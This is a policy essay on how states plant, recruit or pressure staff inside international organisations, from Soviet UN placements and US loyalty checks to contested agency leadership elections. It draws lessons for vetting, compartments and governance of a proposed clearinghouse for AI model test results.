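A state can get an insider in three ways. It can plant an intelligence officer, who applies for a job under a false name or with a false account of a real career. It can recruit an existing employee with money, help with a promotion or an appeal to patriotism. Or it can pressure an unwilling citizen, because the home state often decides whether that person has a job to return to or a valid passport, and whether their family is left alone. Checks before hiring may catch a planted officer, but they won't catch someone whom a state recruits years later, because that employee had nothing to hide when hired. A state can also pressure people with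 spotless records.

### The Soviet system at the United Nations

The Soviet Union used all three methods at the UN. The fullest description is *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), which American intelligence agencies wrote for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. It reports that 773 Soviet citizens worked for the UN and its agencies in 1984, including 69 at the IAEA, 51 at the World Health Organization (WHO), 20 at ICAO and 11 at the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies and telephone networks. About a quarter of the Soviets in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers, and every Soviet employee there had to help the KGB, the Soviet security service, if it asked.

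The foreign ministry in Moscow nominated Soviet citizens for UN jobs; they did not apply themselves. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved the nominees, and the UN took them on secondment. The KGB invented careers for its own officers to put on the forms. The UN's information office in Moscow, which the KGB staffed and controlled, then did the paperwork, so the UN was in effect relying on the KGB to vouch for its own officers.

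Each Soviet employee handed over the whole UN salary to a finance clerk at the Soviet mission and got back what a Soviet diplomat of the same rank earned, plus 10 per cent. The practice began in the early 1960s, after the ambassador to Austria complained that young graduates at international organisations earned three times as much as he did and were buying Western cars. By the 1980s these kickbacks brought in an estimated $20 million a year, mostly from other countries, whose contributions covered 90 per cent of the salaries.

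For a clearinghouse, the effect on the employees matters more than the money. The Soviet mission set their real pay and evaluated their work, and a KGB security officer monitored them. They had to report every contact with a foreigner, so they avoided meeting Western friends in the UN's coffee shops, where someone might see them. Employees under this much control could hardly refuse a request for a document, even if they did not want to spy.

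Moscow also worked hard to win and keep useful posts. It stayed below its share of jobs under the UN's geographical quotas to strengthen its claim to the next vacancy it wanted. It sometimes put forward an outstanding candidate, and when it had none it falsified a CV. When a KGB officer in a senior political post went home for a year, a Spanish manual labourer who worked under Soviet supervision filled the post until the officer could return. Gely Dneprovsky, the Soviet head of personnel at the UN in Geneva from 1978 to 1983, gave allies temporary contracts that did not need New York's approval, so that they could later apply for permanent posts as internal candidates.

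The KGB wanted posts in personnel offices because the files there showed who had debts, a failing marriage or a grievance, and so might be open to recruitment. Soviet officials could also help their agents get jobs and block the promotion of colleagues who would not cooperate. A clearinghouse might guard its technical reports closely but keep its personnel files on an ordinary office system. An intelligence service that obtained those files would have a list of people to approach.

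Much of what the Soviet staff obtained was not secret. They read drafts early, passed advance copies of speeches to Soviet diplomats and shaped the papers that conferences would discuss. From the late 1950s, jobs in the IAEA's libraries and research offices gave them legitimate access to Western equipment, software and databases. A UN job was also good cover. Kirill Chekotillo, a GRU officer, toured American research institutes posing as a German working for the UN on the law of the sea, and so learned how advanced American oceanography was. He resigned after the United States complained to the secretary-general. A job at the clearinghouse would give similar access to AI laboratories.

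American intelligence agencies had an interest in making the Soviet presence look alarming, and their account appeared months after the United States had left UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, complaining of its politics. Independent evidence supports their main point well, but their numbers less well. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes a British Foreign Office file, declassified in 2021, according to which Soviet intelligence had thoroughly penetrated the UN in New York and Geneva by the 1970s. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet under-secretary-general who defected in 1978, said half of the Soviet staff were intelligence officers or had intelligence tasks. He had secretly worked for the CIA before defecting, so the American report may well be based partly on his testimony.

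Switzerland was neutral and had less reason to exaggerate. In 1980 its government estimated that at least 200 of about 650 Soviet officials in the country were spying, though that count was not limited to UN staff. Court cases provide firmer evidence. In May 1978 the FBI arrested two Soviet employees of the Secretariat as they collected a film of anti-submarine secrets. Their supposed agent in the US Navy was working for the FBI, and prosecutors won convictions. The UN itself had acted in 1956, when Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld dismissed a Soviet translator, Viktor Petrov, for activities outside his official duties, according to the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Press Release No. 2447* (1956).

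The system's existence is well established, but the figures of a quarter and $20 million are American estimates. The article's author thinks Western governments surely used the UN as cover too, on a smaller scale, but says documents are hard to find.

### American loyalty checks

The United States also wanted to influence which of its citizens worked at the UN. Matthews (1953), in *The Acting Secretary of State (Matthews) to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told 62 American posts abroad about a secret arrangement the State Department had made in 1949 with Trygve Lie, the UN's first secretary-general. The department warned Lie about American staff and applicants it suspected of being Communists. Most of the evidence was classified, so the warnings came "in the most summary terms" and Lie had to judge people without knowing the details. He also believed he could not dismiss anyone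 simply for being a Communist, so he had to find other grounds in the staff rules.

The arrangement did not stay secret for long. In 1952 a federal grand jury and a Senate subcommittee questioned American UN employees about Communist membership and espionage. Several refused to answer, citing their constitutional right against self-incrimination, and Lie dismissed them. Time reported that three lawyers he had consulted, an American, a Briton and a Belgian, advised him to dismiss active members of the US Communist Party. In January 1953 President Truman signed Executive Order 10422, which set up loyalty investigations of the roughly 2,000 Americans then working for the UN and of every American applicant.

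Several governments disliked this, including those of Canada, France, India and the Netherlands. Some delegates said privately that the UN could not keep an independent secretariat if staff depended on the approval of their own governments. Matthews expected most members to give way only if convinced that American support for the UN depended on it. He warned that Congress would otherwise probably withhold money or make it illegal for Americans to take UN jobs without clearance. A bill with criminal penalties was already before the Senate. The United States then paid a third of the UN's regular budget.

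The investigations damaged the Secretariat well beyond the loss of the people they removed. The Harvard Crimson's *Plate Glass and Politics* described the staff as "absolutely demoralized" and the building as full of fear. The grand jury's inquiry had produced no indictments by early 1953.

Eleven of the dismissed Americans won $179,420 between them at the UN's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes. Some governments argued that the General Assembly could refuse to pay because it controlled the budget. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion, and in *Effects of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954) the judges held by nine votes to three that the Assembly had to pay, because it had created a real court whose judgments bound the whole organisation. A clearinghouse needs a similar tribunal, with awards its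 members can't refuse to pay. Otherwise, a director under pressure from a large contributor could dismiss staff without compensation.

The checks continued for three decades. Officials searched government files for "derogatory information", and if they found any, the FBI carried out a full investigation. A Loyalty Board then gave an opinion on whether there was reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty to the United States. The State Department passed this opinion to the organisation, which formally still made the decision. Breyer (1984) noted in *David Ozonoff, Plaintiff, Appellee, v. William P. Berzak, et al., Defendants, Appellants* that the WHO had agreed to these checks for Americans and apparently had no such agreement with any other country.

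David Ozonoff, the doctor who brought that case, had passed a full FBI investigation in 1970 to write a monograph for the WHO, and would have needed another check to work there again. The appeal court held that the order violated his freedom of speech because it counted political advocacy, in very broad terms, as evidence of disloyalty. The government had not identified any harm that would follow if people like Ozonoff were not investigated.

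A lawsuit by William Hinton, an agricultural expert who had written several books about China, ended the US programme of loyalty checks on Americans working for the UN. The government had cleared him in 1980, 1981 and 1982 to advise on a grassland project in Inner Mongolia for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. In 1983 his clearance stalled for some twenty months and he received no UN offer, so he returned to the project as an employee of the Chinese government. Troutman (1986), in *Hinton v. Devine*, held the whole order behind the checks unconstitutional. The judge also objected that the government had investigated every employee, whatever the job, without identifying any sensitive posts. According to the journal note *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*, the injunction forbade the government to advise any international organisation about the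 loyalty of any American citizen, so the checks no longer had a lawful purpose.

Moscow told its citizens what to do at the UN, while Washington mostly tried to keep out citizens it distrusted. The American system was much less intrusive in daily life, and Americans could challenge it in court, as Ozonoff and Hinton did. But both governments strongly influenced which of their citizens could become international civil servants, and the UN accepted this.

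### Borrowed staff and the home state's power over them

A seconded employee who falls out with the home government may also lose the international job. This happened to Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet translator who had become a UN programme officer, according to the legal summary published by the United Nations (1987). On 8 February 1983 his superior told him that he intended to request an extension of Yakimetz's contract, which was due to expire in December. The next day Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States, and the day after that he resigned from his Soviet government posts. In November the UN told him that it would not extend his contract. An aide to the secretary-general told The New York Times that an extension needed Soviet consent and that "the Soviets refused".

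Yakimetz argued that after more than five years of good service he was entitled to reasonable consideration for a permanent post. The UN's tribunal ruled against him. It held that a permanent appointment, unlike the renewal of a secondment, did not require the home government's consent, but that the secretary-general was free to decide whether to offer one. The International Court of Justice could review only certain legal errors. In May 1987 it found by eleven votes to three that the tribunal had made no error about the UN Charter. It also noted that there was no evidence that a member state had broken its promise not to influence UN staff.

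Schwebel (1987), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, found it impossible to believe that anyone had considered Yakimetz fairly. Soon after Yakimetz applied for asylum, the secretary-general barred him from the UN's buildings, including the cafeteria, until his contract ended. The UN said the ban was meant to avoid disruption, because Yakimetz was at the centre of a dispute between two member states. The secretary-general also never acknowledged his application for a permanent post. Schwebel was the American judge in a Cold War dispute, but the facts he relied on are in the record, and they make his argument the stronger one.

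A government that lends an analyst from its AI safety institute to a clearinghouse could ask the analyst for a rival company's test results and end the loan if the analyst refuses. Under the rule in the Yakimetz case, the clearinghouse could offer the analyst a permanent job but would not have to, and its director would have good reason to avoid a quarrel with a member. The founders could write into the statute a right for borrowed staff to a fair hearing for permanent jobs. Some governments would probably then stop lending people, which would hurt a new clearinghouse because many of the experts who can evaluate advanced models work for governments and borrowing them costs little. The sensible compromise may be to accept borrowed staff for general work and keep them away from the most sensitive files.

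Permanent staff remain exposed to their home states too. Meng Hongwei was president of Interpol, the international police organisation, and a vice-minister of public security in China. In late September 2018 he flew to China from France, where Interpol has its headquarters, and disappeared. His wife reported him missing to the French police. On 7 October the Chinese authorities announced that they were investigating him, and Interpol received his resignation the same day, apparently while he was in custody. In January 2020 a Chinese court sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for taking bribes. His wife says the case was political.

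No public evidence connects Meng's detention to his work at Interpol, and he may have been guilty. But China did not notify Interpol in advance, and Interpol accepted his resignation without hearing from him in person. Immunities that protect officials in the host state give them little protection when they visit home. A junior analyst with parents in Tianjin, or in any city whose government detains people without explanation, would understand that risk without an explicit threat.

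### An intern and a national expert

Two European cases show how organisations discover insiders, if they do. In 2022, an alleged Russian officer seeking an internship at the International Criminal Court travelled as Viktor Muller Ferreira, a 33-year-old Brazilian. His real name is Sergey Cherkasov, according to JURIST's *Netherlands intelligence service says it caught Russian spy attempting to infiltrate ICC* (2022), and the Dutch intelligence service, AIVD (2022), identified him as a GRU officer. The Netherlands refused him entry that April and put him on the first flight back to Brazil, where a court later convicted him of using false documents. Russia has described him as a wanted drug trafficker and asked for his extradition.

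The International Criminal Court had apparently accepted Cherkasov as an intern. The internship would have given him access to the court's building and computer systems while it was investigating alleged Russian crimes in Ukraine, according to JusticeInfo's *Russian spy 'tried to penetrate International Criminal Court'*. A Dutch service told the court about the case and protected it, as another Dutch service had protected the OPCW in 2018.

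The Hungarian case involved recruitment and pressure among allies. For *Inside the Fall of Viktor Orbán’s Secret Brussels Spy Network*, Panyi, Bové and colleagues (2025) interviewed more than a dozen insiders and EU officials about Hungarian intelligence officers who had worked in Brussels as diplomats between 2012 and 2018. The officers' service had used state databases to check the background of every Hungarian at the European Commission who might be useful. One officer asked a Commission official to sign a recruitment paper and, knowing that money would not persuade the official, offered to fund an organisation the official cared about. The official refused. Other officers pressed Hungarian staff to rewrite passages in Commission reports. The interviewees did not know how many people had agreed to help.

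Another of the diplomats, whom the article calls E., had met Hungarian officials for coffee and asked about their contacts. A colleague of E. then asked one of the officials for internal documents, saying "We’re both Hungarians, working for the same goal." The official refused and later found E.'s name in the Commission's staff directory. Hungary had seconded E. as a national expert to an EU security unit that did counterintelligence. Two Hungarian officials wrote to the Commission's security department. One recalls the department replying that the matter was not serious, since E. did not work on anything relevant to Hungary and would leave within days. According to the officials, E. had access to the EU's entire personnel database.

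The Commission opened an investigation after the articles appeared. Its report, seen by Politico, confirms that Hungarian intelligence officers worked from the country's mission and approached EU officials, but dates the operation to 2013–2016 (bne IntelliNews, *EU investigation confirms spy network at Hungarian diplomatic mission in Brussels*, 2026). In May 2026 the Commission announced that it had found no evidence of a successful recruitment and no serious security breach. It cleared Olivér Várhelyi, a Hungarian commissioner who had headed the mission from 2015 to 2019 and denied knowing about the network (Zsiros, *EU clears Hungary's Várhelyi in Brussels spying probe*, 2026). The Hungarian government has also denied the allegations (TVP World, *Hungary spy scandal resurfaces*).

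The Commission's spokesman added that the Commission had reached its conclusion with the tools available to it, but those tools are limited. The Commission can't search homes or read the Hungarian service's files, and an official who had been recruited would probably not have admitted it years later. The finding therefore shows that the network existed, which the investigators could check, but is weak evidence of whether it succeeded.

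### Why a clearinghouse can hardly vet its own staff

A clearinghouse could itself ring former employers, confirm degrees and look for gaps in a CV. These checks would expose a careless liar, but Cherkasov's false identity took years to build. An investigator needs police, bank and border records and intelligence files to find out whether an applicant has met foreign intelligence officers, has unexplained money or really grew up in the town on the birth certificate. States hold this material, and an international body has no power to demand it.

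The applicant's home state usually knows most about them, but it may be the one planting the officer, as the Soviet Union did. Even if it has no such plan, a request for a check tells it who is about to handle secrets. In the EU, officials who need access to classified documents are screened by their own country's intelligence service. One Commission official told Panyi and colleagues that the EU thereby "paints a target on its own people". Screening would identify a Hungarian anti-fraud investigator to the service that, according to the same journalists, had tapped the phones of anti-fraud investigators in Hungary.

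The clearinghouse could ask the host state instead. The Dutch service's success with Cherkasov is a good argument for this, but it would effectively give the host a veto over appointments, which it could use to keep out an honest analyst from a country it dislikes. A rival of the candidate's home state might also have useful files, but it might invent a suspicion or refuse to explain one. Lie faced unexplained suspicions after 1949, when he received warnings without evidence.

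Perhaps the best available way to screen candidates is to collect warnings from several states and let an independent panel weigh them, without rejecting anyone on a single state's word. But an intelligence service with a source inside another service will not risk that source to help a clearinghouse choose a technician. The panel would often have to rely on hints, and would sometimes decide wrongly.

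### The arithmetic of compromise

Vetting is imperfect, so the founders should ask how likely it is that at least one employee is working for an outside party. Suppose the clearinghouse has 40 employees, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of being compromised. The chance that all 40 are clean is 0.98^40, or about 45 per cent, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 55 per cent. In a compartment of five people, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent.

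The 2 per cent is an assumption, as nobody has measured the true rate. The table shows how much the answer depends on it.

| Assumed chance for each person | At least one insider among 40 staff | At least one insider in a compartment of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 5% |
| 2% | 55% | 10% |
| 5% | 87% | 23% |

Even if each employee has only a 1 per cent chance of being an insider, a body of 40 has a one in three chance of employing at least one, so a clearinghouse that relies on everyone being trustworthy is taking a large risk. Compartments limit the damage at every rate in the table, because a technician who works for an outside party can do much less harm without access to the file on an unrepaired fault.

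The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because states recruit in groups. A government may lend four people at once, and an insider in the personnel office may hire friends, as Dneprovsky did. In an extreme case, the 40 employees consist of ten groups of four, and each group has a 2 per cent chance of being wholly compromised and is otherwise clean. The average number of insiders is still 0.8. The chance of having any falls from 55 to about 18 per cent, but if there are any, there are at least four.

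A rule that two people must approve the release of a file gives much less protection if staff are compromised in groups. If each person has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised and the chances are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 1 in 2,500. If either both are compromised or neither is, the chance is 1 in 50. The two people should therefore come from different countries and have been hired by different managers.

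Intelligence services would also care much more about the five people who can read test results for unreleased models than about the accountant. If their efforts raised each of those five people's chance of being an insider to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one insider in the compartment would be 41 per cent, about four times the figure in the table. Small compartments therefore need closer supervision. Rotating people through them has a benefit but also adds risk, since each newcomer is another person who might be compromised.

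The rate must also differ between countries. If four of the 40 employees came from a state that placed its citizens the way Moscow did, and a quarter of the people it placed were intelligence officers, there would be about a 68 per cent chance that at least one of the four was an officer. With a risk that high, the clearinghouse would be tempted to exclude the citizens of certain countries altogether.

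### Screening by nationality

The usual objection to such screening is that it unfairly punishes people for their passport and drives out experts the organisation needs. The American loyalty checks support both points. Hinton passed three checks and still lost a contract because of an unexplained delay, and Ozonoff was unwilling to go through a second investigation to do medical work. The loss of experts would be greater in AI, since many of the world's best researchers were born in China, including a good number who work in American laboratories. A clearinghouse that would not employ them would understand less of what it received. China would also have little reason to send reports to a body that treated its citizens as suspects, and nor would the United States if the ban applied to Americans.

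Nationality is also a poor guide to which individuals are a risk. Cherkasov had a Brazilian identity because officers who pose as foreigners can reach information that "would be inaccessible to a Russian national", according to an AIVD statement quoted by iNFOnews. A ban on Russians would not have kept him out. Recruits can come from friendly countries. Arne Treholt, a Norwegian diplomat at the UN in the early 1980s, met his KGB handler in the UN's library in New York, and a Norwegian court convicted him of spying in 1985.

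Hungarian staff in Brussels were the main targets of Hungary's intelligence service, but they were also the people who recognised E., refused to help and warned the security department. A ban on Hungarians would have removed the best witnesses and left E. working among colleagues with no reason to be suspicious.

Nationality still matters because a home state may have power over a staff member. Soviet staff, unlike Swedish staff, could not refuse their government and keep their jobs, and an employee whose family lives under a government that punishes relatives is easier to pressure. A clearinghouse can ask applicants directly whether they are on loan from a government, whether a ministry is holding a job open for them or topping up their salary, and whether they could stay abroad with close family if they fell out with their home government. A Chinese researcher who has lived in Canada for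 fifteen years and an American officer on two years' leave from the Pentagon would give very different answers, and the American would look like the greater risk.

The questions should also apply only to sensitive posts, and the American programme failed in court on this point. Judge Breyer thought a doctor at the WHO needed little scrutiny because the work was scientific and not political. That reasoning would not fully apply to a clearinghouse, where a purely scientific job might involve reading about a working attack on a rival country's models. But most staff would never open such a file, and there is no good reason to investigate people who run the website or write public guidance as if they did.

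Such a rule would still be unfair to some honest analysts, who would lose their place in the most sensitive compartment because their parents live in a country considered a risk. The clearinghouse could limit the harm by keeping their pay and rank unchanged and by giving them reasons they could challenge before a tribunal. It would have to apply the same test to citizens of every member state, including Americans.

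## Leadership, votes and money

A clearinghouse can keep an analyst with strong ties to a government out of its most sensitive compartment, but it can hardly exclude its director, who hires the staff, settles disputes about what a report may reveal and signs the alerts. Every candidate for that post will be a citizen of some state, and many will have spent their careers in its government.

Governments behave as if the top posts matter. In 2019 China campaigned for Qu Dongyu to head the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). According to press reports collected in Lam and Fung's *Mapping China’s Influence at the United Nations* (2021), it cancelled $78 million of Cameroon's debt to get a rival candidate to withdraw and told its supporters to photograph their ballot papers as proof. Western powers hold on to posts more quietly. The General Assembly decided that, as a general rule, nobody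 should succeed a compatriot in a senior UN post, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*. Yet France has long monopolised the top job in the peacekeeping department, and the United States the top job in the political affairs department, according to Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024). It is less clear what governments gain from this effort.

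### A Chinese and an American chief at the telecoms union

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has had a Chinese secretary-general followed by an American one. Houlin Zhao held the post from January 2015 to December 2022, after eight years as deputy, according to his ITU biography, *Houlin Zhao*. Members re-elected him in 2018 with 176 of 178 votes.

Zhao's best-known remarks concern Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. In April 2019 the United States was urging its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks because China might use the equipment for spying. Zhao told reporters in Geneva that there was "no proof so far" (Miles 2019, *Huawei allegations driven by politics not evidence*). He also wanted Huawei to have an equal chance to bid for contracts (Engadget 2019, *UN says US fears over Huawei’s 5G are politically motivated*). In another interview he said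 that Huawei had to follow all security standards and had "no other choice" (The National, *UN's ITU says no evidence Huawei 5G equipment poses security concerns*).

The remarks were defensible. A British oversight board had reported serious defects in Huawei's software a week earlier, but British security officials did not blame the Chinese state for them. But the ITU writes standards and does not inspect equipment for hidden access, so Zhao was putting a UN agency's name behind a judgement it had no means of making. A clearinghouse director who defended a company like this would do more damage, because listeners would assume that the director had read the files.

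"New IP" was a bigger test. In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese state telecoms companies and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU work on a new basic protocol for moving data across networks. They argued that the existing one could not support future uses such as holograms. Western governments and the Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that maintains the existing protocols, objected that no replacement was needed. Critics also feared that it would give state-controlled network operators more power over what users could send. The ITU's members never agreed to start the work, although some of the ideas came back under other names.

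Zhao could not have adopted New IP, so its failure does not show that he was neutral. A secretary-general manages the staff, prepares the budget and speaks for the organisation. Governments and companies negotiate technical standards in study groups, and the director of the standards bureau, whom members elect separately, was a South Korean throughout Zhao's two terms. A conference of all member states sets the ITU's mandate every four years. Between conferences, a 48-member Council controls the money, and a 12-member Radio Regulations Board settles disputes about airwaves and satellites (Alexander 2026, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*).

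The contest to succeed Zhao was largely about internet governance. In 2021 Russia and China had jointly called for the ITU to have a larger role in it, which the United States and its allies opposed. In September 2022 Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who had worked at the ITU for almost three decades, beat Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy minister who had also worked for Huawei, by 139 votes to 25. Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, so the result is weak evidence of what members thought of the two candidates' plans. In November 2026 Bogdan-Martin stood unopposed and won 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*.

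Alexander, a former US official, welcomes the 2026 elections because they leave democratic nations "in control of ITU leadership". Americans had objected when China seemed to be gaining that kind of control. In 2020, Chinese nationals headed four of the UN's 15 specialised agencies, which caused unease in Washington (Brookings, 2020). By January 2023 a Colombian, a German and an American had taken over three of the four posts.

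Having an American chief has not given Washington control of the ITU either. China won seats on both the Council and the Radio Regulations Board in 2026. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that governments brought proposals both to widen and to limit the ITU's role in the internet, and that the ITU's closing announcement did not explain how they had resolved them. The decision belonged to the 179 states that attended the conference.

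A clearinghouse director would have more freedom than an ITU leader. Delegates from many countries argue over an ITU standard for months before it takes effect. A clearinghouse would have to issue an urgent alert within hours, and members could not see which facts the staff had removed or how long the staff had held the original report.

### The election at the patent agency

The closest parallel to a clearinghouse election took place at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) in Geneva, which handles international patent applications. WIPO keeps applications confidential until they are published, normally 18 months after the first filing. James Pooley, an American former deputy director general, called them "in effect the world's most concentrated collection of cutting-edge technology" (quoted by Lam and Fung). Like test results for an unreleased AI model, the applications lose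 much of their value to a spy once they are published.

In early 2020 the favourite to lead WIPO was Wang Binying, a Chinese national and deputy director general who had worked there for almost thirty years. Lam and Fung (2020), in *China already leads 4 of the 15 U.N. specialized agencies*, described the vote as China's bid for a fifth agency. The Trump administration campaigned openly against Wang, arguing that a country it accused of stealing intellectual property on a huge scale should not control the agency that protects such property. China's ambassador in Geneva replied that Washington was pressing other governments to vote against Wang and turning a professional contest into a political one. On 4 March 2020 WIPO's Coordination Committee chose Daren Tang, the head of Singapore's patent office, by 55 votes to 28. The ballot was secret, so nobody can say how many members voted out of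 worry about the files and how many because of American pressure or Tang's merits.

The American argument was reasonable, although Washington published no evidence that Wang had ever misused an application. A director general can reorganise departments, replace the head of security and decide who investigates a leak, and a Chinese citizen with family at home would be exposed to the pressure that a home state can apply to any of its nationals. But Wang had already been a senior official for years, and if WIPO's controls were too weak to trust her as director general, they were probably too weak to trust her as a deputy. China also had its own reasons to want the files kept safe, since in 2019 it had overtaken the United States as the largest source of international applications.

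Pooley's own experience shows that nationality is only part of the problem. He had accused an earlier director general, the Australian Francis Gurry, of serious misconduct, including secret shipments of American-made computers to North Korea. WIPO called the shipments ordinary technical assistance, and a UN sanctions committee found no violation. Whoever was right, Gurry's nationality had not reassured Pooley, and member states had known little about the shipments until staff told outsiders.

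### What happens after a compatriot takes over

Two economists recorded who held the roughly 80 most senior posts in the UN Secretariat each year from 1947 to 2007, and divided each country's share of the posts by its share of world population. The ratio was highest for Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. Sweden had 0.1 per cent of the world's people and 4.3 per cent of the posts. Americans held more than 30 per cent of the posts in the early years, though their share fell until about 1980. China averaged 1 per cent over the period.

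Diplomatic effort predicted these gains better than anything else the economists tested. When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points. This is a correlation, and the data end before China's recent campaigns. They also cover only who won the posts, not what the winners did with them.

Countries tend to gain staff at a UN agency when one of their nationals leads it. A study of 25 agencies from 1996 to 2022 compared each country's staff numbers before and after one of its nationals became head or deputy head. The country's professional staff grew about 4 per cent a year faster after the appointment, so a country that would otherwise have stayed at 100 professional staff would have about 120 after five years. Support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally, did not increase. Some of the gain came from voluntary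 funding, which home states increased when a national was in charge, because donors often have a say in who works on the projects they pay for.

The study's design is fairly strong, since it allows for lasting ties between a country and an agency, and staff numbers showed no unusual trend before the appointment. But it leaves out consultants, who do much of the UN's work, and does not separate senior from junior staff or test whether the additional staff changed any decision. The average effect would be small in a clearinghouse of 40 people, where a group of four compatriots growing by an extra 4 per cent a year would take more than 17 years to double. But a director could place one loyal person in the unit that edits alerts with a single appointment, which these statistics would not pick up.

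Chinese agency heads fit the general pattern. Fung and Lam (2021) found in *Staffing the United Nations* that Chinese staff numbers rose faster at agencies with Chinese heads, though from a low base, and that Americans and Europeans still far outnumbered Chinese staff at every level. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the number of Chinese professional staff grew from 43 to 99 between 2004 and 2015, while the number of Americans fell from 477 to 366, according to The Loop, a political science blog.

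Having more of the leader's compatriots on staff doesn't necessarily change what an agency does. In *China's Leadership of IOs*, Arias and Hulvey (2024) examined 12,481 projects that 11 UN agencies ran between 1988 and 2022. They found no clear evidence that having a Chinese head led an agency to give more projects to countries that vote like China in the General Assembly, or fewer to countries that vote like the United States. This was true both during the head's term and afterwards.

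Arias and Hulvey also used LinkedIn to recruit 200 people who had worked for international organisations, and asked them to choose between invented projects. Some respondents read that the agency's head was Chinese, others that the head was American or Swiss. The head's nationality hardly affected their choices, and a project's official priority mattered most. This is weaker evidence than the project data, because respondents could not win a promotion by pleasing an invented head.

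Aid projects are also a poor stand-in for confidential reports. Arias and Hulvey warn that their method would probably miss narrower influence, such as Chinese pressure over Taiwan. The civil aviation agency ICAO received Taiwan's officials as guests at its assembly in 2013 and did not invite them in 2016, when its secretary general was Fang Liu, a Chinese national. Between the two assemblies, however, Taiwan had elected a government that Beijing disliked. The WHO invited Taiwan to its assembly as an observer every year from 2009 to 2016 and stopped in 2017, under the same head, Margaret Chan of Hong Kong, who is also a Chinese national. At ICAO, too, having a Chinese chief may have made the decision easier without causing it.

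Leaders may influence a UN agency's language more than its spending. Lam and Fung compared the annual reports of 54 UN departments and agencies with Chinese official documents. Organisations whose leaders came from China, or from countries that vote like it, used more of Beijing's terms, such as "Belt and Road Initiative". Leadership may not be the cause, since an agency may mention the Belt and Road more often because it has projects there. Wu Hongbo, who had headed the UN's economic and social department, told Chinese state television in 2018 that where national sovereignty and security were concerned, "we will undoubtedly defend our country's interests."

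The clearest drawback of a chief from a great power may be lost trust. Arias and Hulvey asked 1,070 people in Brazil and France about the UN after telling them that a Swiss, a Chinese or an American had become head of a UN body. The UN's perceived legitimacy was about nine percentage points lower under the Chinese head than under the Swiss one, and about five points lower under the American. The respondents were members of the public, and heads of security at AI companies might react differently. But companies could refuse to send reports to a clearinghouse, so even unfair suspicion of its director would reduce the number it receives.

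Australia's Lowy Institute concluded in 2022 that China's efforts at the UN did not necessarily produce influence. That seems a fair summary of these studies. They suggest that routine favouritism by chiefs is modest, but they cannot rule out a rare intervention in an important case.

### Washington and the heads of the weapons inspectorates

*Personnel Is Power*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that Chinese officials can face "grave threats and pressure" to serve their government, while Americans tend to honour their oaths as independent civil servants. The detention of Interpol's president supports the first claim. But the comparison is incomplete, because a powerful state can also pressure a chief who is not its citizen.

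José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague. Its members re-elected him by acclamation in 2000, a year early. He then tried to persuade Iraq to join the treaty against chemical weapons, which would have brought the OPCW's inspectors into the country while Washington was moving towards war. In early 2002 the United States, which paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, demanded that he resign and accused him of financial mismanagement and ill-considered initiatives. Bustani says that John Bolton, then the US under-secretary of state for arms control, gave him 24 hours to leave. Bolton has confirmed that they met and that he offered Bustani a dignified exit, but says the problem was Bustani's incompetence.

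Bustani refused to go, and a first American attempt to remove him failed in the OPCW's Executive Council. The United States then called a special conference of all the members, which dismissed him on 22 April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Many governments were evidently unwilling either to defend him or to vote against him, and the American share of the budget was surely one reason.

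Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for the OPCW. In July 2003 it set the dismissal aside. The judges held that members could not end a director-general's fixed term at their discretion, because that would leave officials open to political pressure. They awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages. By then the OPCW had a new director-general and the invasion of Iraq was over. The tribunal did not decide whether Iraq was the real motive for the dismissal, and the evidence that it was comes largely from Bustani's own account and the timing.

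The IAEA's Mohamed ElBaradei survived a similar campaign. In March 2003 he told the UN Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger were forgeries, which undercut part of the American case for war. American agencies later intercepted his calls with Iranian diplomats. Officials told The Washington Post that the calls contained no evidence of wrongdoing. The United States argued that no agency head should serve more than two terms and looked for another candidate, but found nobody who could win. The IAEA's board reappointed ElBaradei in June 2005, and the United States joined the consensus.

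Legal protection probably had little to do with the difference between the two cases. ElBaradei had a well-known public position and strong support on the board, and Washington had less credibility on the subject after it invaded Iraq and found no weapons of mass destruction. A new clearinghouse would be more like the OPCW in 2002, a young organisation with a little-known director.

Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, succeeded ElBaradei after winning a close election in July 2009. In a cable that October, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, the US mission in Vienna reported that Amano was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and Iran. According to the same cable, Amano also said that developing countries rightly required him to be fair and independent. Critics cited the cable when the IAEA published a much tougher report on Iran's past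 nuclear weapons research in November 2011.

The cable is an American account of a private conversation, and Amano, who had just won by a narrow margin, had reason to flatter his main supporter. The IAEA's later conduct counts against the idea that he simply followed Washington. After Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, the agency continued to report for more than a year that Iran was complying with the deal's limits. Still, the cable did lasting harm because Iran could cite it whenever it disliked a finding. If a clearinghouse director privately reassured one member, the others could use the same argument against every alert.

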